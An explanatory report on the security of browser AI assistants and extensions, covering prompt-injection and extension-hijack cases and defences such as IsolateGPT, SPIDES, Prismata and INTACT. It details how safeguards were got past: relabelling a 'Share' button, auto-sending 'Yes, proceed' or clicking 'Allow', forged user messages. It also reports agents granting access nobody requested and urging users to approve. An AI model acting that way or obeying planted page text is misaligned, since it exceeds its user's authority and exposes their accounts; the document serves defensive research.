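Developers can use similar tools to test an assistant before release. Some companies allow their agents to visit only approved websites, so testers can't send them to a page prepared for the test. *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that sits between the agent and the web and inserts injections into real pages from approved sites. The program can hide the text in a comment in the page's code, make it invisible or write it as ordinary prose, and it can try six positions on the page. Developers using Gemini Nano would have to repeat such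 tests after every model update.

An attacker who targets a local model can run the whole search unobserved on their own computer. The sandbox experiments gave the attacker another advantage, because the program knew the user's task. Someone who posts a comment usually has to guess what readers will ask their assistants, but not when the target is an extension that runs by itself with the same instructions on every page, like the two in the Chrome test. The attacker can install the extension, rewrite the comment until it works, and then post it.

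## Can another browser extension take over the assistant?

Suppose the user in the running example installs a third extension, which adds a dark mode to web pages, and its developer turns out to be malicious. The dark-mode extension can't read the mail assistant's memory or open its session with the model. But the mail assistant relies on things outside its own process, such as the webmail page it reads, and another extension can alter some of them.

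### What one extension can do to another

Content scripts from different extensions can run in the same web page. Each normally gets an "isolated world", with variables that other scripts can't access, but they all work on the same DOM. If the dark-mode extension has access to the webmail site, it can insert a sentence into an email, and the mail assistant will collect it with the rest of the message. The extension can also delete text, such as a warning that the sender is unknown.

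Many chatbots have their text box on an ordinary website, where any extension with access to that site can read or rewrite a question before the user sends it. Other extensions can't do this to a text box in an extension's own side panel, but an attacker can still draw a fake panel on the web page and wait for the user to type into it. SecurityWeek reports that the security company SquareX demonstrated this attack against Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas browsers.

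An extension can also interfere with network traffic. Chrome's declarativeNetRequest feature, which ad blockers use, lets an extension give the browser rules for blocking, redirecting or altering requests. An extension can instead replace the functions that a page uses to send requests. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes this method in deceptive AI-themed extensions.

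Finally, Chrome lets extensions send each other messages by default, though a developer can restrict this in the manifest (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *When AI Takes the Wheel*). A web page can message an extension only if the extension's manifest lists that site under `externally_connectable`. The extension that receives a message has to decide whether to trust the sender.

| Route | What the attacking extension needs | What isolation prevents |
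|---|---|---|
| Alter the page the assistant reads | Access to that site | Nothing, since both extensions work on the same page |
| Alter what the user types | Access to the page with the text box | Reaching a text box in another extension's panel |
| Change network requests | declarativeNetRequest and usually access to the site | Changing privileged parts of the browser |
| Send messages the assistant trusts | No permission if the assistant listens to all extensions; access to the trusted site if it listens only to that site | Using any function that the assistant's message handlers don't offer |

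### How an extension got into Chrome's Gemini panel

The isolation in the third row failed in Chrome's Gemini assistant, which opens in a panel beside the page. The panel loads the web app at gemini.google.com, which a user can also open in an ordinary tab. Unit 42 found that an extension with the declarativeNetRequest permission could run its own JavaScript in the app, whether the app was open in the panel or in a tab.

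When gemini.google.com is open in a tab, an extension that injects a script into it is behaving as expected, because users install extensions to change websites. The page has no more power over the computer than any other site, so the script might read the user's conversation with Gemini but couldn't open files on the disk.

In the panel, Chrome gave the same app additional powers so that it could carry out tasks for the user. Any code running in the app got those powers too, including code from an extension that had no permission to use them itself. The extension needed no action from the user beyond opening the panel. According to Unit 42's report on the flaw, it could then turn on the camera and microphone without asking the user, read local files, and take screenshots of any https site. It could also display a phishing page in the panel, which users would naturally take for part of the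 browser.

Google fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-0628, in early January 2026, in Chrome 143.0.7499.192. NVD's *CVE-2026-0628 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, attributes the flaw to insufficient policy enforcement in the WebView tag, which embeds web content in a privileged page. The record that GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, published on January 6 lists no known exploitation.

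Unit 42 says it reported the flaw to Google on October 23, 2025, while Anti Abuse gives the date as November 23. Unit 42 made the report, so its date is probably right, which would mean the fix took about ten weeks.

The flaw was dangerous because of what Chrome let the Gemini panel do. The panel's answers come from a model on Google's servers, so the flaw had nothing to do with running a model locally, but a panel with the same powers and a local model would have been just as useful to an attacker.

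### The same weakness in other products

Gal Weizman, who found the Chrome flaw, later worked at the company Forever Security, where he applied the same idea to other assistants. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes the design these assistants share. A model on the assistant maker's servers decides what to do, and a component in the browser carries it out. That component takes commands from one trusted web page, such as perplexity.ai for Comet. An extension that can change web pages and network traffic can put its own code in the trusted page and issue commands from there.

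| What the extension could do | Chrome | Comet | Edge | Opera Neon | Claude in Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control the agent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read local files | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Take screenshots | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Use the camera and microphone | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Get the browsing history | No | Yes | No | No | No |

The columns differ according to how much power each company gave its assistant. Comet did worst overall because Perplexity had built the whole browser around an agent. Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw on July 2, 2026, in version 150.0.4078.48. That flaw has a severity score of 4.2 out of 10, compared with 8.8 for the Chrome flaw. The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome have no CVE numbers and rest on Forever Security's own account. All the attacks were demonstrations, and each required the user to have installed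 the attacker's extension.

### Messages from a trusted website

Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, is an extension that accepts messages from pages on claude.ai. In April 2026 the browser security company LayerX showed that another extension could exploit this. LayerX's extension ran a script on claude.ai in the page's "main world", where the site's own code runs, instead of in an isolated world. Messages from the script therefore appeared to come from claude.ai. One of the message handlers in Anthropic's extension passed any text it received to Claude as a prompt.

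Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions such as sending an email, but the script could confirm by repeatedly sending "Yes, proceed". Claude consistently refused some other requests, such as sharing an organisation's file on Google Drive with an outsider. LayerX got around this by relabelling the page's "Share" button "Request feedback" and telling Claude to click it. In other demonstrations, Claude copied code from a private GitHub repository. It also sent a summary of the user's last five emails to an outsider, then deleted the sent message.

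LayerX's claim that its extension needed no permissions is true only in a narrow sense. An extension's manifest has to name the sites where its scripts run, and Chrome's installation warning covers those sites even if the extension requests nothing else. Relabelling a button on Google Drive also requires a script on that page. However, access to claude.ai sounds much less alarming than access to a user's email, even though it could lead to email access through Claude.

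The day after LayerX reported the problem, Anthropic replied that it already knew about it and would remove the message handler. Version 1.0.70, released on May 6, kept the handler but added an approval step in Claude's side panel, where another extension can't click. LayerX then found a way to open the panel in a mode that acts without asking. The news site CyberScoop said in *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* that Anthropic did not respond to its questions. In July, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* that another company, Manifold Security, had warned that six lines of JavaScript could still push Claude into tasks involving Gmail and calendars.

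The underlying mistake was to treat an origin as proof of who wrote a message. The origin identifies the website a script runs on, which is enough to keep out other websites but not to distinguish the site's own scripts from those another extension has added. LayerX recommends authentication tokens for messages between the page and the extension, but a script in the page's main world could probably read or use such a token too. LayerX's advice to tie each approval to one specific action is more promising, because repeating "Yes, proceed" would then have no effect.

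### From the browser to the rest of the computer

The same misplaced trust can extend beyond the browser. Dispatch, a feature for sending tasks from a phone to the Claude Desktop app, also accepted instructions from a signed-in session on claude.ai. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) describes how Forever Security used this to run a program on the user's computer.

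The test extension opened Dispatch on the claude.ai page and sent four prompts asking Claude to install a software package. Claude hesitated because the package was unfamiliar, but went ahead after a follow-up message that seemed to come from the user. Claude's requests for approval appeared on the same page, where the extension's script clicked any "Allow" button once a second. The package then opened the Calculator app. According to the researchers, it could instead have stolen files or installed a backdoor, within Claude's permissions on the machine.

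The attack works only if Dispatch is on, the user is signed in to both the website and the desktop program, and the computer is awake. The researchers believe it could also reach a second computer on the same account, such as a work laptop from a home computer, but they did not test this. They reported the flaw in May 2026 and said in early November that the attack still worked. According to them, Anthropic planned to retire Dispatch by the end of October. According to Dispatch's help page at the time, it was closed to new users, but some existing users could keep it for now. The researchers know of no real attacks.

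This case is relevant to local assistants because many also need a program outside the browser, for example to run a model faster. If that program can do more than answer prompts, anyone who impersonates the assistant can use those abilities.

### Extensions that collect conversations

The attacks that have reached real users are simpler. An extension with access to a chatbot's website can copy the conversation from the page without exploiting any flaw. teiss' *Managing browser extension exploits* (2026) describes a campaign that may have affected nearly a million users, in which malicious or hijacked Chrome extensions collected chat logs and other browser data.

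In another campaign, the malicious extensions posed as AI assistants. They had about 260,000 users, according to eSecurity Planet's *260K Users Exposed in AI Extension Scam*. The extensions asked for access to all sites and displayed a frame from a remote server. When that frame sent a signal, a content script extracted the title and text of the user's current page, which could be behind a login, and sent them to the server. Fifteen of the extensions also had scripts for Gmail that started as soon as the site began to load.

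Both figures count people who may have been exposed, not the conversations or emails the attackers obtained. The second campaign would have been hard to recognise because genuine assistants often ask for the same permission and, as Vekaria and colleagues found, also send page text to their developers' servers.

Genuine assistants also tend to have more flaws and more access. LayerX examined data from over a million company devices and found that AI extensions were 60 percent more likely than other extensions to have a known vulnerability and three times as likely to have access to cookies (Security Boulevard, *Over Permissive and Proliferating, AI-Driven Browser Extensions Create Security Blindspots*, 2026). LayerX sells protection against such risks, and a known vulnerability may not be exploitable.

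### Flaws in extensions written by models

A developer can now have a language model write an entire extension. Liu and colleagues tested how secure these extensions are, using descriptions of 140 extensions based on real ones with known flaws. They asked nine models to write each extension 12 times, with a general instruction to make it work "correctly and securely". An analysis tool then checked whether untrusted data, such as a message from a web page, could reach a sensitive function, such as one that reads cookies.

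Depending on the model, 18.6 to 50 percent of the 140 tasks produced at least one flawed extension in 12 attempts. The chance that any single extension was flawed was much lower. The last column below shows this chance for six of the models, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Tasks with at least one flawed extension | Flawed extensions among all those analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 18.6% | 7% |
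| o3-mini | 28.6% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 29.3% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.0% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.3% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50.0% | 11% |

The flaws were concentrated in certain tasks. If each GPT-4o attempt had carried the same 7 percent risk regardless of task, 12 attempts per task would have produced at least one flawed extension for about 58 percent of the tasks, twice the actual share. Tasks involving logins and cookies were among the worst. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models tended to do worse, but their results are mixed, since Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model, produced the fewest flawed extensions.

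One of GPT-4o's extensions was meant to manage a user's login at the US patent office. It accepted messages from outside the extension and returned the login cookie without checking the sender. Unless its manifest restricted the senders, any other extension could have obtained the cookie. An assistant that made the same mistake could expose the text of an email.

Liu and colleagues manually checked 100 of the extensions that the tool marked as flawed and found no false alarms, but they did not test whether an attacker could exploit the flaws. Because they chose tasks in which human developers had already made mistakes, the rates are probably higher than for extensions in general. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better. Specific instructions seemed to help. When the prompt included an instruction to validate the source of inputs, for example, the patent office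 extension no longer listened to outside messages.

### Does a local model close any of these routes?

A local model closes a few of these routes of attack if the assistant runs in its own panel. The mail assistant's prompts to Gemini Nano go to Chrome's model service without crossing the network, so another extension has no network request to redirect. The conversation also never appears on a chatbot's website, where extensions could copy it. And the developer can package all the panel's code with the extension, so the panel doesn't have to take commands from a website. A cloud assistant can have such a panel too, so this last protection comes from the assistant's design rather than from the local model.

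A website that calls the built-in model has less protection from other extensions. An extension with access to the site can read the conversation on the page. It can also replace the page's `LanguageModel` object with its own, as extensions that imitate the Prompt API do, and then receive every prompt. An extension with permission to access Ollama's local address can change the model itself.

Running the model locally does not protect an assistant from altered pages or forged messages. The mail assistant would still summarise an email that the dark-mode extension had changed, and it would still obey another extension if its own developer had not made it check who sent each message. Local processing also can't stop the dark-mode extension from copying emails directly, because an extension that can change the webmail page can also read it. An attacker gains most by taking over an assistant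 that has more access than their own extension. In the running example, that is the shopping assistant, which can read every site.

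## How can assistants that share a model or a browser be kept apart?

The shopping assistant's model may follow instructions in a stranger's product review. Better training reduces this risk but hasn't removed it, as Chen and colleagues' tests showed. Other defences are designed for cases where the model still follows such instructions. They use ordinary code, which doesn't take instructions from the text of a web page, to limit what the model sees and what actions its answers can trigger.

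### A hub between applications

*ISOLATEGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea behind Chrome's site isolation to assistants that use apps from several developers. In systems such as ChatGPT at the time, the apps' descriptions, their data and the conversation all went into one context window, so one app could give the model instructions about another. In a demonstration, instructions from a ride-hailing app made the model add $10 to every fare its competitor reported.

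IsolateGPT gives each app its own process, memory and session with a model. Apps can't contact each other directly and must send all messages through a hub, which picks the app for each request and asks the user before data moves from one app to another. The part of the hub that passes messages on contains no language model, so an app can't manipulate it with prompts. This separation stopped a malicious ride-hailing app from changing a competitor's fares.

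Wu and colleagues describe each app as having its own model, but in their tests all the apps used GPT-4 through OpenAI's interface. Apps in this design can therefore share weights as long as their sessions and memories stay separate.

Suppose the user asks for an email to John Doe with a report from their cloud drive attached. The request takes the following route:

1. The hub's planning model chooses the email app and notes that it will need the cloud drive app. The hub passes the request to the email app, along with any stored data the user agrees to share.
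2. The email app's model finds that it can't get the file. The app asks the hub for help with file retrieval, without learning which other apps are installed.
3. The hub returns the exact format for a request and a reply, with a temporary identifier for the other app.
4. The email app fills in the request. The hub shows it to the user and, if they agree, passes it to the cloud drive app.
5. The cloud drive app checks the format, fetches the file and returns it through the hub, which asks the user again.
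6. The email app attaches the file and asks for consent before sending the message.

Suppose the email app reads a malicious message that contains instructions to steal documents from the cloud drive and delete the evidence. This attack worked in the version without isolation. In IsolateGPT, the email app has to request the documents from the hub. The hub made its plan before the app read the message, using the user's request, the earlier conversation and the descriptions of the available apps. It can therefore detect that the plan doesn't include the cloud drive and warn the user.

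Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks in which apps tried to control each other or steal data. Without isolation, 20.2 percent succeeded. With isolation, 7.6 percent led to a permission request, each with a warning. The rest failed without involving the user, often because GPT-4 refused. Isolation therefore guarantees that an app needs permission to reach another app's data, but the user may still grant it.

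Both versions answered equally well, but IsolateGPT was slower.

| Type of request | Time without isolation | Time with IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|
| No app | 19.5 s | 21.4 s |
| One app | 32.0 s | 39.2 s |
| Several apps | 30.3 s | 65.3 s |
| Several apps that exchange data | 24.7 s | 49.3 s |

Wu and colleagues report that IsolateGPT slowed three-quarters of the requests by less than 30 percent, but 62 of the 103 requests used one app or none. Requests that used several apps took roughly twice as long, not counting the time a user would need to read the permission requests. In a sample of the requests, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much. Current models are faster than GPT-4, which the tests used, but the extra planning steps would remain.

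Chrome's separate processes and sessions already provide part of this design, but Chrome has no hub that checks messages between extensions. IsolateGPT is a research prototype with public code. It doesn't cover attacks that stay within one app, so a malicious email can still trick the mail assistant into misusing the mail.

### Labels that follow the data

Separating applications doesn't solve the shopping assistant's problem, because one extension reads both the shop and the bank. Information-flow control, an idea from the 1970s, works with smaller units. Each piece of data gets a label that records whether it comes from a trusted source and who may read it. When a program combines two pieces, the result counts as untrusted if either piece was, and only those who may read both pieces may read it:

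R = R₁ ∩ R₂

Once a model has read a stranger's review, the software treats everything the model writes as untrusted. The software then doesn't have to work out whether the review contained malicious instructions or whether the model followed them.

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adapts this to browser agents. The user lists trusted origins, and the operators of those sites label the HTML of their pages. For example, a shop would mark a product's name and price as trusted, a customer's review as untrusted, and the last digits of a saved card as readable only by the user and the shop. Everything on other sites counts as untrusted and public.

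SPIDES also labels the agent's context, meaning everything its model has read so far. The context starts out trusted and public. If a piece of text would make this label stricter, SPIDES hides the text and gives the model a placeholder such as "[var_2]". The model can pass the hidden text to a quarantined model, which has no tools, and the answer is stored behind another placeholder. The first model can also choose to read the text itself, but then the context takes on the stricter label for the rest of the task.

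Before each action, SPIDES can apply two checks:

- **Trusted action:** neither the context nor the data in the action is untrusted.
- **Permitted flow:** the site receiving the data is among the permitted readers of both the context and the data.

A click, a navigation or a form submission on a trusted site must pass the trusted-action check, because the user may have an account there. The same actions on other sites must pass at least one of the two checks, as must filling in a form on any site without submitting it. SPIDES always allows the assistant to read a page but never to run arbitrary code. If an action does not pass the required check, SPIDES asks the user.

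### The shopping assistant under this policy

Suppose the shop and the bank have labelled their pages and the user trusts both. The user asks whether a pair of boots is waterproof. One review contains instructions for AI assistants to send the balance in the bank tab to attacker.example and then transfer money to the attacker.

The shopping assistant can ask the quarantined model whether reviewers got wet feet and pass the answer to the user. The malicious review may make the answer wrong, but it can't cause a transfer because the quarantined model has no tools.

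The assistant might instead reveal the review to its main model, which might then obey it. The context is now untrusted but still public.

| What the model tries | What SPIDES does |
|---|---|
| Read the bank tab | Allows it, but replaces the balance with a placeholder |
| Type the balance into a form on attacker.example | Asks the user, because the context is untrusted and only the user and the bank may read the balance |
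| Enter the attacker's account number in the bank's form | Allows it, because the number is public and the form isn't submitted |
| Click "Send" on the bank's page | Asks the user, because an untrusted context may not trigger an action on a trusted site |

This policy also inconveniences honest users. If the user now asks the assistant to buy the boots, SPIDES requires approval even though the request is genuine, because the context remains untrusted.

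The policy doesn't prevent every mistake either. While the context is trusted, SPIDES lets the model send private data to any site, on the assumption that the user wanted this. If the model misinterprets a request, it can therefore still enter the balance into the wrong form.

### How well SPIDES works

To test SPIDES, Zverev and colleagues built a closed network of 28 websites with correct labels, 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. In most attacks, they let the attacker choose the model's next actions as soon as the model had read the malicious text, so those results don't depend on the model's ability to resist.

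They also tested SOPGuard, a defence by Wang and colleagues that asks for approval when an agent carries data from one origin to another. The table gives the results for each model, calculated from the published breakdowns. SPIDES stopped every attack with all five models.

| Model | Tasks completed without defence | Tasks completed with SPIDES | Attacks successful without defence | Attacks successful with SOPGuard |
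|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% | 96% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% | 95% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% | 93% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% | 72% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% | 58% | 53% |

SPIDES lowered the completion rate by 5 to 11 percentage points for the first three models. Opus 5.5 completed more tasks with SPIDES than without it, because Anthropic's safety filters blocked some tasks involving passwords or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid that text from the main model.

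SOPGuard failed so often because many attacks stay within one origin. For example, an agent can post a customer's private details in a public comment on the same shop's website. Another defence, Untrusted Content Masking, hides strangers' text but doesn't track the quarantined model's answers. It stopped all attacks that gave the agent instructions, but let through 43 to 63 percent of those that planted false data for the agent to act on.

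The zero in these tests shows only that the rules work when the labels are correct. Zverev and colleagues also assumed an ideal user who rejects every unsafe request and approves every safe one. SPIDES made an average of 1.84 approval requests per completed task. Model use cost $0.37 to $1.42 per task with SPIDES, about twice as much as without it.

The biggest obstacle is that site operators would have to label their pages and keep the labels correct. Zverev and colleagues compare this to the accessibility information that many sites already provide for screen readers. But if an operator forgot to label reviews, they would be trusted by default, which is more dangerous than distrusting them by default. The labels also treat each origin as a single reader, so they can't always distinguish a private message to a friend from a public post on the same site.

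Zverev and colleagues used the same model for the main and quarantined roles in SPIDES, so it could run on a shared local model and would need only two separate sessions. However, they tested only large cloud models, and a small model might complete far fewer tasks when it has to work with placeholders.

### Labels without the site's help

*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) has a language model assign the labels, so it doesn't depend on site operators. Because the page being labelled could fool this model, Prismata strictly limits what the model reads.

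A web page is a tree of nested elements. To decide whether a button belongs to the user's task, the labelling model is given only the task, the button and the elements that enclose it. For the bank's "Send" button, the enclosing elements might be the page, the payments section and the transfer form. A malicious comment elsewhere on the page isn't included, so it can't influence the decision.

Prismata labels content from the outermost element inwards. If it reaches a section called "Customer reviews", it marks everything inside as user content without reading the reviews. A label can never give an element more rights than the element around it has. In a separate step, Prismata removes content the task doesn't need and makes any remaining untrusted content read-only. When the two steps disagree, ordinary code enforces the stricter result.

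An attacker can influence the labels only if their text is on the path to a button or link and nothing earlier on that path reveals that the text is untrusted. Villa and Tan examined 90,408 pieces of untrusted content from real websites and found that only 94, about 0.1 percent, met both conditions. Of those, 79 led to ordinary links. Language models also did the labelling for this count, so the figures depend partly on their accuracy.

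In the main test, copies of real web applications showed pop-ups designed to get the agent to click. Prismata reduced the average success rate of these attacks from 85.5 to 0.7 percent. When there was no attack, the agent completed 29.9 percent of its tasks without Prismata and 26.6 percent with it, a loss of about one in nine of the tasks it could have done. Because the agent completed so few tasks even without Prismata, the test is weak evidence of how Prismata would affect a good agent.

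Over 20 tasks, the combined duration of all model requests rose from about 1,650 to 4,130 seconds, although some requests ran at the same time. The extra labelling raised the estimated cost from $1.11 to $1.62. The increase would have been much larger if Prismata couldn't reuse labels on pages with the same structure.

Prismata depends partly on a model's judgement, so it offers a weaker guarantee than SPIDES does when its labels are correct. Villa and Tan compared six models, including Qwen3-8B, which is small enough for a laptop, with a human expert on 20 harmless pages. The expert would also have allowed at least 93 percent of the elements that each model left available. But a single wrong label on an important button could still let an attack through.

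In the running example, Prismata would let the shopping assistant read the reviews but disable the bank's "Send" button, because a question about boots doesn't require a payment. It would not stop a fake review from praising leaky boots. If the user asks for an email to a friend, Prismata has to leave the message box usable, so planted text might still influence what the assistant writes there.

### Planning one element at a time

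Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, limits the planning model in a similar way. In a browser, a paragraph can't click a button, regardless of its wording. An agent removes this protection when it gives its model the whole page as one text, because the paragraph's wording can then lead the model to click. Iqbal's system, INTACT, shows the model one element at a time and asks whether the task requires an action on that element.

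The model also sees the user's request and a list of earlier actions, but no text from other elements. INTACT's code links each answer to the element it was about. If a review says to click "Send" in another part of the page, the model can at most propose clicking on the review, and INTACT rejects that click because a plain paragraph isn't clickable.

INTACT also records which company's script created or changed each element, and prompts the user before acting on anything from a third party. A browser's normal rules are not enough because an advertiser's script can write a button into a shop's page. On 1,270 real pages, the browser's standard method attributed 58.7 percent of third-party elements to the site itself. According to Iqbal, Chrome's agent hides frames whose origin is unrelated to the task, but not content that a third-party script writes into the main page.

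Iqbal tested INTACT on 1,091 real pages with an inserted attack, and told the model to follow any instructions it found. A conventional planner followed 73.1 percent of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8 percent produced a harmful step, and each of these steps would have required the user's consent. Most involved a fake form field or button, such as one labelled "Continue". In 546 attacks of this type, INTACT never copied the private data the attacker wanted, because the model never saw the data and the attacker's field together.

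Without an attack, 979 of the 1,091 tasks would have required no permission. Iqbal puts the loss of function at 3.7 percent of tasks, those for which a language model judged only the conventional plan suitable. This estimate is probably too low, because the judge couldn't decide on about a third of the plans and rated twice as many of INTACT's plans unsuitable as conventional ones. Nobody carried out the plans to see whether they worked. The design is poorly suited to tasks that require comparing values across a page, such as finding the cheapest boots.

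Planning a typical task with INTACT took 83 seconds instead of 2.5, because it made 55 calls to the model instead of one. Iqbal estimates that parallel calls could reduce the time to 12.5 seconds. Parallel calls would help less on a laptop, where they compete for the same processor. A typical plan required the model to read about 50,000 tokens, half of them from a cache. At the speed Addagada's measurements imply for a small model on an Apple M4, reading the uncached half would take about a minute.

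INTACT treats everything from the site's own server as trusted, including customer reviews. A review's text can't trigger a click elsewhere, but if the review contains a link, INTACT would treat that link as the shop's own and might follow it without the user's confirmation.

### Fewer tools and fewer sites

Developers can use much simpler limits today. Vardanyan (2025) recommends several in *Building Browser Agents*, written after a year of running a commercial browser agent. For example, an agent that copies customer records into Salesforce should be able to reach only the customer database and Salesforce. The code then blocks the transfer if instructions on a page lead the agent to try sending the records elsewhere.

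The shopping assistant has to read too many shops for its developer to list in advance, but it doesn't need access to other tabs to answer a question about boots. If its tools worked only in the current tab, the review couldn't be used to reach the bank. The attacks in mint.security's test depended on tools that could act on any open tab. Chrome's activeTab permission enforces such a limit even if the extension's developer turns malicious, whereas a limit in the extension's own code protects only against outsiders.

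The tools also need a list of allowed destinations, because an extension can send simple requests even to servers outside its host permissions. A shopping assistant that is allowed to send data only to its own price service can't send the user's data to attacker.example. The list is less useful for the mail assistant, which can message anyone through an allowed webmail site.

Vardanyan also suggests blocking clicks on elements that contain words such as "refund", "delete" or "transfer" until the user confirms. This is easy to add but unreliable. A bank's button may be labeled "Send", the page may be in another language, or another extension may have renamed the button, as in LayerX's attack on Claude. A rule based on what the button does would be safer, but a browser often can't determine this.

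Vardanyan's most general advice is to replace one powerful agent with several specialised ones. This suits the running example, since neither the mail assistant nor the shopping assistant needs the other's tools. They can still share a model, because the limits apply to their tools, not to the model's weights. Vardanyan didn't measure how many attacks such limits stop, and sells a browser agent with a similar design.

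### When the agent clicks "Approve"

Many assistants ask the user to confirm payments, messages and other actions that can't be undone. Whether this works depends on who can answer the question. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) tested agents in a simulated browser session where the user was already signed in. The user asked only for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. A two-sentence note on the page said the export was blocked until someone cleared an access review, and recommended the "default positive option".

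In one scenario, the agent followed a link, pressed "Approve access" and gave an outside application access to the user's account. In a second, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks, and the agent registered an attacker's address to receive the account's billing events. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 completed the unauthorised action in all 73 runs that had no defence.

The approval page was meant to confirm that the account holder agreed, but it failed because the agent could click the button. The same weakness let other extensions approve Claude's requests on claude.ai. A confirmation for an agent therefore has to appear where neither the agent's tools nor a page's scripts can reach it, such as in the browser's own interface.

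A written warning to the model did not reliably stop attacks. Hossen told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise access and that page text was untrusted, but 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded. Only 1 of 10 succeeded on another version of the pages that openly marked the note as untrusted. A developer who tests a warning on pages marked this way could badly overestimate how well it works.

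Hossen then moved the check to the service that grants access. Before the agent starts, the service receives the exact permissions that the user's task names, such as a specific application's access to a specific account. It rejects everything else. In 70 runs with this check, the agent tried to grant access every time, and the service always refused. The action went through in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it.

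The exact comparison of account names mattered for Claude Haiku 4.5, which tried to approve the wrong account in all five runs when the user named Billing Workspace Archive and the page requested access to Billing Workspace. GPT-5.5 distinguished the two accounts in all eight of its runs.

The check works only if the service gets the right list. In the test, a program extracted the list from two fixed forms of request, and nobody has shown how to extract it reliably from everything a user might ask. Each scenario also used only one malicious note, and the attack's perfect success rate doesn't apply to all wordings. On an earlier version of the pages, a less direct note fooled Claude Haiku 4.5 in 4 of 10 runs and GPT-5.4 in none.

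Even a confirmation that only the user can answer may fail, because a user who trusts the assistant might approve the request on its advice. In 49 of the 53 runs where the service refused to grant access, the agent's final answer advised the user to approve the request. The confirmation should therefore take the recipient, account and amount directly from the request and leave out the model's explanation.

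Frequent questions also teach people to agree without reading, which Vardanyan calls "permission overload". The effect on a defence is easy to estimate. If a share a of attacks leads to a permission request and the user approves a share q of these, the share that succeeds is

a × q

With INTACT, 12.8 percent of attacks would get through if the user approved every request, and 6.4 percent if the user approved half of them. Even the higher figure is far below the 73.1 percent for the conventional planner, so most of INTACT's benefit doesn't depend on the user. SPIDES depends more on an attentive user, since it asks almost twice per task and its published results assume that the user always answers correctly.

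### What protected hardware adds

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the operating system can't read. On Arm chips, this feature is called TrustZone. It divides the device into a normal world, which runs the operating system and apps, and a secure world with its own memory.

Two research systems, TZ-LLM and FlexServe, run language models this way. TZ-LLM stores the model's weights in encrypted form and decrypts them only in the secure world. This mainly benefits the model's maker, because the phone's owner can't copy the model. FlexServe is also meant to protect the user's data from an attacker who has taken over the operating system. Much of the design of both systems is aimed at speed, because a large model needs a lot of protected memory and access to the phone's AI processor.

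Protecting the weights does little to keep the mail assistant and the shopping assistant apart. It would make tampering with the model harder and probably stop the attack in which Gao and colleagues' spy program shares the model file's memory. Protecting prompts also guards the model's working memory against other programs. But both assistants would still send their text to the same protected service, which would have to keep their sessions and caches separate. The email also starts in an ordinary browser, where a compromised operating system can read it before it reaches the secure world. A malicious review can also manipulate a protected model as easily as an unprotected one.

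Phones and tablets with Arm processors are the most likely consumer devices for such systems, since most already have TrustZone. However, the device maker controls what runs in TrustZone's secure world, so users and extension developers cannot add a protected model. Most Windows laptops with Intel or AMD processors have no suitable counterpart. Intel dropped its earlier technology, SGX, from newer consumer chips, and both companies offer newer alternatives mainly on servers.

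### Which defence fits which problem

The defences address different problems, so a browser or an assistant may need several of them. In the table, "deployed" means the defence is available in an existing product, though not necessarily in every browser or model server.

| Defence | Leak, tampering or misuse it addresses | What it leaves open | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate processes and sessions | One extension directly reading another's memory or conversation | Timing leaks and altered pages | Deployed in Chrome |
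| Separate KV caches | Guessing another application's prompt from response times | Memory errors and spying through the processor's caches | Deployed as an option in vLLM |
| Login or secret token for a local model server | Websites and unauthorised programs changing the model | Misuse by an authorised program | Deployed in Open WebUI and most NemoClaw setups |
| IsolateGPT | One app controlling another or taking its data | Attacks within one app | Research |
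| SPIDES | Planted text causing actions on trusted sites or leaking private data | Wrong labels, careless approvals and the model's own mistakes | Research |
| Prismata | Planted text causing actions outside the user's task | False content and misuse of allowed actions | Research |
| INTACT | Text in one part of a page causing actions in another | Links in user content and slow planning | Research |
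| Limited sites, tools and destinations | An assistant reaching data or recipients it doesn't need | Attacks within the allowed sites and tools | Site permissions deployed; other limits up to each developer |
| Confirmation by the user | Unwanted payments, messages and deletions | Careless approval, or an agent or script that clicks the button | Deployed in several assistants |
| Checking permissions against the user's task | Agents granting access the user never requested | Services that don't receive a correct list | Research |
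| Protected hardware | Theft of weights and, in FlexServe, of prompts by a compromised operating system | Prompt injection and leaks between sessions in the protected service | Research |

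## Should browsers offer every website a shared model?

Chrome let extensions prompt Gemini Nano for almost a year before it gave websites the same access in May 2026. Users have to install an extension before it can prompt the model, but they only have to visit a website and click. The makers of Firefox and Safari oppose the change, and Microsoft held it back in Edge. Much of the argument is about competition and compatibility, so it would continue even if the model were perfectly secure.

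### Chrome's case for one model

Websites can already download models and run them in the browser, but they can't share them. Google's *An experimental polyfill for the Prompt API*, which offers a substitute for browsers without the API, lists this as a drawback of its local version. With a model in the browser, a small site could caption a visitor's photos without paying a cloud provider or receiving the photos. Rupert (2026), in *small language models in the browser*, describes making a compelling prototype for free, with no server or API key, before discussing the arguments against the API.

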